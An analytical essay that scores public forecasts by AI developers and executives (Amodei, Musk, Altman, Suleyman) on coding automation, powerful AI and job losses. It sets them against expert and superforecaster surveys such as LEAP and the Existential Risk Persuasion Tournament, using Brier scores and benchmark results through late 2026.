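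Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, followed on October 26. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Anthropic wrote in the filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro noticed that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The company also doesn't explain how much of this code reaches production without human changes.

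| Month | Claude's share of Anthropic's code | What counts | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Not stated | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Closer to 90% than 50% | All useful code, including throwaway scripts | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Over 90% | Software behind new versions of Claude | Anthropic, via Tech Newsday |
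| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", undefined | Anthropic, via Montoro |

September 2026 is the earliest month for which a claim of 90% is credible without a generous measure. That is 18 months after the forecast, and Amodei had allowed at most six. A defender could argue for January 2026 by counting experimental code, but that would still be four months late. Nobody has published a figure showing that Anthropic had reached 90% by the September 2025 deadline.

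Greenblatt's replacement forecast may have been slightly early too. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code between December 2025 and June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's figure for production code was still "more than 80%", though its count had gaps and the true share may have been higher.

### Everyone's code

Many people took Amodei to mean all code, and nobody has measured AI's share of that. The blogger John Gruber had suspected that the twelve-month version would look ridiculous by March 2026. When the date came, he guessed in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI probably was writing at least 90% of the day's new lines. He thought Amodei had wrongly made it sound as though AI would replace the lines people write. He reasoned that people might be writing about as many lines as before, while AI wrote ten times as many for programs that otherwise wouldn't exist.

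Figures from GitHub, the website where most open software projects keep their code, give his guess some support. In a footnote, Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits (saved batches of changes) in all of 2025, or around 19 million a week. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. If people had kept up the 2025 pace and AI accounted for all the growth, AI would have made about 93% of the commits. This estimate is rough because commits vary enormously in size, people with AI tools may commit more often themselves, and much commercial code isn't on GitHub. A separate study by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This shows that agents are spreading, but not how much of the code they write.

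The forecast may have come true for the world's code at about the same time as for Anthropic's, mostly because the total amount of code grew so much. Even if it did, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much more useful work gets done.

### The markers for powerful AI

The deadline for Anthropic's larger forecast, of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, has not yet passed. Redwood Research takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, or the first half on a charitable reading. Greenblatt's July 2027 test is based on the charitable reading.

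Anthropic published no intermediate milestones, so Greenblatt derived his own from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress in which systems of roughly the ability Anthropic predicted arrive in September 2027. Anthropic's date was six months earlier, and by October 2025 the real world seemed to him about four months behind the scenario, so he compressed the scenario's remaining events into about 60% of the time. He also assumed fairly smooth progress, since a forecast that depended on a sudden breakthrough would have no useful milestones.

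| Month | What should be true if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months and, with some management, can do a junior research engineer's job |
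| December 2026 | AI fully or almost fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully or almost fully automates AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this. He thought December 2026 would look like the March 2026 row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast.

Greenblatt's main reason was a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR times how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continued, that length would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt halved this to allow for the messier work inside an AI company, which gives about one working day.

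He considered several objections. One was that AI might speed up AI research long before it could replace engineers, but he calculated that engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. Another was that a breakthrough might come, but breakthroughs large enough to change the trend in automated software engineering seemed to happen about once a decade. He had more sympathy for a third objection. Eighteen months earlier, AI could hardly do any software work on its own, so the trend was new and the people extrapolating it might be fooling themselves.

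### How 2026 compares

The third argument turned out to have some merit. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, instead of every seven as it had before. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. On Greenblatt's trend line, AI would not have reached 16 hours until the end of the year.

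Progress was still slower than Anthropic's date required. If we halve METR's 16 hours, as Greenblatt did, we get 8 hours, or a one-day task, which is the March marker. The June marker is two weeks, or about 80 working hours. Going from 8 hours to 80 takes 3.3 doublings, which would take another 13 months at four months each. METR's figure is a minimum, so the real gap may have been smaller. But in the same essay, Anthropic expected that AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks "in 2027".

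Estimates of speed look better for Anthropic. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believed the true gain was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even a twofold gain would have exceeded the March marker of 1.8. The comparison is inexact, though, because the poll asked about output, while Greenblatt meant a gain as valuable to the company as having engineers who work 1.8 times as fast.

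Research was further from full automation than coding was. In one experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

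Anthropic looked for moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure alone doesn't show that AI has better research judgment than people, because it covers only moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

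Greenblatt's timeline required that, in September, AI could usually finish tasks lasting many months. OpenAI announced a research "intern" that month that could do some tasks lasting a few days. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) gives the February share as 0% and describes Claude as doing the work "por sí solo" (on its own), a larger claim than leading it. The growth is remarkable either way, but 26% is far from the full automation of engineering that the timeline places in December.

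Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI research speeds up so much that capabilities improve at twice the previous pace. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company told investors in its stock market filings on November 2 that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, judging by the models it expected to have rather than its current ones. Eight days later, it announced that it had met the threshold.

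Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared that announcement with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. Anthropic wrote there that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. But this means the November 2 forecast came true on the basis of another forecast. Anthropic made both, and nobody outside the company could have scored the November 2 forecast.

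By Greenblatt's calculations, actually doubling the pace would have a larger effect than making every engineer ten times as fast. Anthropic has fallen behind the timeline, but it could make up much of the delay if it is right about its next models.

However, the company has become less definite about dates. *When AI builds itself* includes a diagram of the stages of AI development that dates the stage in which models build and train their successors "20XX?". Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, had confirmed in September 2025 that something like the early-2027 forecast was still Anthropic's view. The essay neither renews nor retracts that forecast. Anthropic remains interested in the idea, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps build better AI, as the company's core business plan.

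Greenblatt had written in advance how each side should react to different outcomes. If engineers had been three times as fast by June and AI had usually been finishing multi-week tasks, he would have raised his estimate from 6% to about 15%. If progress in 2026 was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he would move toward earlier dates and Anthropic should move toward later ones. Progress on task length, the measure with the best evidence, has been in that range in 2026.

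### Musk, Altman and OpenAI's intern

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, said in an April 2024 interview that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive "next year, within two years". Those dates passed at the end of 2025 and in April 2026. "Smarter" could mean many things, and AI already beat nearly everyone at some kinds of problem. But two months after the second date, Anthropic, which had an incentive to describe its models favorably, still reported large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue. If "probably" means 70% and the forecast is counted as wrong, Musk's Brier score is 0.49.

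Sam Altman's forecast for 2025 is harder to grade. In January of that year he wrote that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The words "may" and "first" make the forecast very easy to meet. Anthropic's engineers merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024, and the amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. A fair judge could count that as an agent changing a company's output. But most people who heard the forecast probably expected to notice agents at their own jobs, and by that standard Altman was wrong.

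OpenAI announced its research intern on schedule, which is the clearest success among the developers' dated statements. But the intern was a target, so meeting it shows little about how well OpenAI forecasts. The word "intern" can also cover a wide range of abilities, which made the target easier to meet. For comparison, Greenblatt's junior engineer for the same month was supposed to handle projects lasting many months.

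A forecast about mathematics was more clearly right, but the people who made it did not work for an AI developer. AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano publicly disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a probability of more than 16%, and Christiano less than 8%. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its models.

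### What public scorecards count

AI Forecast Ledger (2026) is a website that grades public predictions about AI and links to its evidence. By August 15, 2026, it had settled 5 of the 12 forecasts on its list and found that one, the Olympiad medal forecast, had come true. The four it judged wrong were Amodei's 90% forecast, Musk's and Altman's predictions, and a 2016 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that people should stop training radiologists.

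The 20% success rate does not measure how often developers' forecasts come true overall, because the website's stated aim is to log "the loudest public predictions", which are not typical. Suppose developers make 80 modest forecasts, of which 80% come true, and 20 bold ones, of which 10% come true. They are right 66 times out of 100, but a scorecard of only the bold forecasts would show a 10% success rate.

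Five cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, which they aren't, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

The order in which forecasts settle distorts the rate further. The ledger lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away. His forecast could be proved wrong next year, but it can't be proved right until the 2030s. A forecast that something will happen soon can be proved right at any time, and is proved wrong as soon as its date passes without the event happening.

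A bigger problem is that counting hits and misses ignores the probabilities forecasters gave. Yudkowsky gets the ledger's only hit for an event that he may well have thought unlikely, though he was right to think it likelier than Christiano did. At 16% his Brier score would be 0.71, against 0.85 for Christiano at 8%, so both did badly, Yudkowsky somewhat less so. Someone who gives each of five events a 20% chance and sees one of them happen has a hit rate of 20% and is perfectly calibrated.

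The ledger has strengths. It publishes a rule for each verdict, saves copies of its sources and keeps a history of its changes. In late June it withdrew its first verdict on Hinton, and a week later it reinstated a verdict with better evidence. It also has two AI models check verdicts without seeing the original grade. One of them is Grok, a slightly awkward choice because Musk's company develops it and the ledger also grades Musk.

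### Are the errors one-sided?

In all of the developers' clear misses, progress was slower than they expected. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within months, and it took a year and a half. Musk expected AI to be smarter than anyone by now. In May 2026, AI was not yet writing "essentially all" of Anthropic's production code, two months after Amodei had thought it might be.

Missed deadlines are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because a forecast with a deadline is only counted as wrong if the event comes late. If someone predicts that AI will do something by June and it does so in March, people call the forecast correct. Counting missed deadlines would therefore make even an unbiased forecaster look too optimistic. A fairer test compares the event with the forecaster's median date, since about half of events should come before it. On Greenblatt's reading, Amodei's median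 was 4.5 months, and the event took 18 months. Musk's median was probably some time in 2025, and the event hasn't happened yet. Only these two forecasts can be tested this way, because OpenAI gave a target rather than a forecast and Altman's claim is too vague to have a median.

Amodei's and Musk's forecasts both missed, which would happen about one time in ten if they were independent and had a 65% and 70% chance of coming true, respectively. They weren't independent, since slower AI progress than expected would make both fail, and they became famous partly for being bold. So the most prominent forecasts lean toward early dates, but there is no good way yet to tell whether the rest do too.

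Forecasters with no company to promote underestimated AI progress in the same period. Greenblatt's trend line lagged actual progress by at least six months, and Christiano thought the Olympiad medal very unlikely. The midpoint between Amodei's and Greenblatt's forecasts of AI capabilities in 2026 would have been more accurate than either forecast.

The executives correctly predicted the direction of change in coding but not its speed. Predictions about AI's effects are harder to judge, partly because scorers confuse them with predictions about its capabilities. Hinton said that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, which is a claim about capability. AI Forecast Ledger graded it by the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But AI could have become better at reading scans without any radiologist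 losing a job. Hinton contributed to the confusion by advising people to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if hospitals would stop hiring them.

Amodei has complained about the same mix-up. He said in September 2025 that people thought his 90% forecast was false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers", which he had not predicted. Apart from Hinton's ten-year-old remark, Altman's is the only settled forecast here about effects, and it could fairly be graded either way. That is too little evidence to show that developers are worse at predicting effects than capabilities.

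## Forecasts by people with less at stake

If developers predict early dates because such predictions benefit them, people who know nearly as much but have less to gain should expect slower progress. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has been collecting forecasts that help test this. About once a month, it asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) five or six questions.

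*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. A total of 339 experts answered at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, answered the same questions, as did 1,400 members of the American public.

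LEAP's questions come with written resolution criteria. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year to take part and awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward people for reporting what they believe. Earlier surveys of AI researchers mostly lacked such rewards. The best known are Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Murphy and colleagues note that people who replied to the survey Grace's team published in 2018 had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not, and that such people expected human-level AI sooner. A survey can therefore lean toward early dates just because of who replies.

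LEAP's panelists have some stake in the subject too. About 28% of the experts who replied had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Many people in that movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI. When the institute gave less weight to answers from experts with these ties to correct for the difference, the overall results barely changed.

### Slower than the chief executives

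Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's forecasts with statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. According to their summary, these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That is slightly inaccurate, because they quote Hassabis as putting AGI five to ten years after August 2025. In December 2024, Musk made the boldest prediction, giving a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

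The median expert expected much less. In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. AGI would count as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agreed that it existed.

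The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts saw a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining the median expert's estimates gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

These dates are more than 20 years later than Anthropic's, but part of the gap comes from LEAP's definition of AGI. A system could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as Anthropic predicted, and still not meet that definition because it did worse than good professionals in a few occupations or was too expensive.

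### The 23% that was not a probability

Murphy and colleagues made a mistake in reporting one of their most prominent results. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid progress" scenario. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. But they had asked the experts to predict what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030.

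The blogger titotal explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why the two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to do so even if it doesn't. Under the scoring rule LEAP used, her best prediction of the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If we run the same calculation backward, an expert who predicted a 23% vote share would see only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. The original wording may therefore have made the experts sound more confident in rapid progress than they were. If so, they disagreed with the chief executives even more than it seemed. This is uncertain because some panelists probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster said he had.

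The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question itself, saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a vote gives the institute something to score. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable but would have asked for a plain probability too. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panelists may have taken that as a baseline and given higher forecasts as a result.

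Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, replied that the mistake had no large effect on its main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. The comparison with chief executives also relies on other questions, including the later one about AGI, in which respondents were asked for a probability.

### Industry members forecast like everyone else

The forecasts of the panel's industry members barely differed from those of its academics, economists and policy staff. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on 68 forecasts and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. This suggests that a job in the AI industry is not enough to bias someone's forecasts, since such a bias should have led the industry members to expect faster progress than the others.

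The groups are small, so any single comparison could miss a real difference, but the comparisons are more informative together. Experts as a whole tended to forecast faster progress than the public did. A randomly chosen expert gave a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. If industry members had differed from the other experts by that much, a rough calculation suggests that about 70 of the 204 comparisons involving them would have been significant, but only 32 of the full set of 408 were.

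This is evidence against the simplest theory of bias, that anyone paid by an AI company predicts fast progress. It is much weaker evidence about the people who run those companies.

Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip company Nvidia. If those 20 leaned strongly toward early dates and the other 56 did not, the group's average would show only a small part of that difference. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people the institute invited but only 8% of those who replied, and the lab staff who didn't reply may have had different views.

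A chief executive also has more to gain than an employee does, and speaks to investors. An employee who fills in a LEAP survey has nobody to impress and can win a prize for accuracy. The two could therefore give different dates even if they believed the same thing. LEAP's results are also consistent with founders having been unusually bold to begin with or having seen better evidence, although their own researchers see much of the same evidence.

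### The Olympiad and other surprises

Having less at stake did not make outsiders' forecasts accurate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do.

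| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI reached its actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI reached its actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI reached its actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

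Superforecasters' Olympiad forecasts have a Brier score of 0.95, and experts' have 0.84. Both are much worse than the scores for the dates that Amodei (0.42) and Musk (0.49) missed, which are based on probabilities inferred for the two men.

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters, who had a better forecasting record. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as high a probability, so they scored about six bits better in total. All four outcomes depended on how fast AI was improving, so they are closer to one test than to four independent tests.

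The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur, and it would have failed badly on AI. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

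Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about risks later in the century. The results so far do not support using short-term records to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### LEAP's experts against the results of 2026

LEAP's experts have made the same kind of error, though most of their forecasts are for 2030 or later. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The advance was real, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier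 models had solved one each, for a total of three.

In its spring 2026 survey, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. That is a stricter standard than the 50% success rate used for METR's 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at the 80% success rate.

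The largest surprises have been in mathematics. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Problems like these might take a doctoral student several days. The best score was 19% when the survey began and 29% by August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%, presumably for the same tiers.

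Tier 4 is a separate set of much harder problems, and panelists who expected slow progress pointed out in 2025 that AI solved fewer than 10% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 would very likely pass 75% on the easier Tiers 1–3, four years before the median expert expected, though the result does not settle the panel's question, which covers only those tiers.

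The experts also made predictions about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organizations that support Lean, a proof-checking language, endorsed the proof the next day.

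LEAP's question may take longer to resolve. It requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. A majority of five specialists must then agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that, as of early December, the Clay Institute calls the proof historic but won't pay the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it. If the question resolves "yes" for 2027, the median expert's 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81.

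Some experts had better reasons for their low numbers than this score suggests. Several pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Others doubted the technology. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. The president knew the problems well and had no AI company to promote, but the statement proved wrong within 17 months.

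The panelists have started to expect a larger impact from AI. The institute asked them in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large that impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Their financial interests probably changed little in those nine months, so they most likely revised their forecasts because the evidence changed.

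### Enthusiasts without a company

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Most heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many therefore shared the chief executives' expectations, even though they didn't run companies themselves.

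| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
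| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Their benchmark forecasts were about right on the whole. Two were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. Their revenue forecasts were much less accurate and were too low, although one might expect AI enthusiasts to exaggerate revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

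Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their predictions for the coming year as those who expected them later.

The survey also relied on OpenAI to decide the answers to four questions, which were about whether it would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. This weakness is hard to avoid when developers hold the evidence. OpenAI dropped one of the four categories, persuasion, in April 2025, so nobody could score that forecast.

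### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic has compared its employees' forecasts with those of people outside the company. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of employees and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. On average, employees thought AI could do 75% of their own work by 2030, while Americans with jobs thought it could do 28% of theirs.

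The survey suggests that Anthropic's staff believe in fast progress, which makes it harder to argue that the company's forecasts are made up for investors. It doesn't show that staff share the company's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, because a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a much weaker prediction.

The gap of 52 percentage points is also a poor measure of how working for a developer affects a person's forecasts. Anthropic's employees know more about AI than most Americans and benefit more from using it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. LEAP's experts, few of whom work for a leading developer, also expected faster progress than the public in 71% of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain even if Anthropic's employees had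 no financial stake. AI researchers at universities would be a better comparison group than the general public.

A gap between developers' forecasts and those of even a well-chosen comparison group can't show who is right. Later dates than Amodei's and Musk's would have been more accurate. But the superforecasters were badly wrong about the Olympiad, as was the median expert about the Millennium problems, although they had much less to gain from being believed.

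Outsiders draw on insiders' claims, so a small gap between the two groups' forecasts doesn't prove that insiders are unbiased. Many LEAP panelists who gave high chances of AI solving a Millennium problem cited a January 2025 claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive. He said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one and might do so within a year and a half. If his claim was biased, the forecasts that relied on it were too, and comparing them with his claim would not reveal the bias.

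Comparing a developer's public forecast with what its own employees predict on LEAP in the same month would be more telling. Those employees chose to work for the same company and have seen much of the same evidence, but they have no investors to persuade. If they consistently gave later dates than their employer, the difference would be hard to explain by who joins the company or by what insiders know. The institute has 20 such panelists spread across five companies, which is too few to tell whether they do.

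## Job-loss and extinction warnings and the interests behind them

Developers have warned that AI will put huge numbers of people out of work and that it could kill everyone. They have been giving both warnings for long enough that outsiders can check whether the message changes with the speaker's incentives.

### Half of entry-level jobs

The best-known job forecast appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on May 28, 2025. Amodei said that within one to five years, AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" the danger. He had spent that day on stage promoting what his company's models could do.

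Amodei said critics tell him "You're just hyping it up", and suggested they ask themselves what would follow if his warnings were right. He also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and pointed out that the tax was not in his economic interest.

Amodei gave no method for his forecast. Axios describes a chain of events in which models keep improving, the government says little, workers don't notice, and employers then replace people almost overnight, but the article doesn't explain how the forecast's numbers follow from these events. Nobody defined an entry-level white-collar job either, so nobody can check whether half of them have disappeared. The unemployment rate is the only part of the forecast that outsiders can easily check, and the forecast period ends in May 2030.

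Other executives made similar predictions. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would probably have AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that AI would replace half of white-collar workers. In September, when Amodei repeated his warning, Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) reported that 20 chief executives its writers had just spoken with were all reducing their hiring plans.

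Sam Altman's position is less clear. In a September 2024 essay he wrote that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think". By summer 2025 he was warning that many jobs would disappear completely, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the executives' change of message. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he still expected AI to displace more workers.

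Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest deadline. He said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Mousicos (2026) quotes the forecast in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* but does not explain how Suleyman reached it.

### The softer message of 2026

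On May 5, 2026, Amodei discussed the Jevons paradox onstage with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a worker's whole day and make that worker about ten times as productive. Employment would then hold steady only if customers bought about ten times as much of the work.

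Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei undercut this theory almost immediately by saying that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Markets need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain, so the paradox is least reassuring when change is fast.

Altman went further three weeks later, speaking by video at a conference in Sydney. *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), a report by CommBank, the bank that hosted him, says he described OpenAI as "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. According to Carrier Management (2026), he explained that his "intuitions were just off". This explanation suggests that the original forecast was also based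 on intuition.

On June 8, Suleyman said he expected AI to help white-collar workers with their tasks rather than replace them. This may not contradict his February forecast, which was about tasks, not jobs. But anyone who heard that AI would "fully" automate an accountant's tasks could reasonably have concluded that the accountant would be out of work.

Amodei then returned to his warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He wrote that he wanted to give governments and companies time to prepare, not to be a "prophet of doom". He still saw a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses, which he thought might be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly. He also thought powerful AI was likely if current trends lasted another year or two, so he had not become cautious in his predictions about the technology itself.

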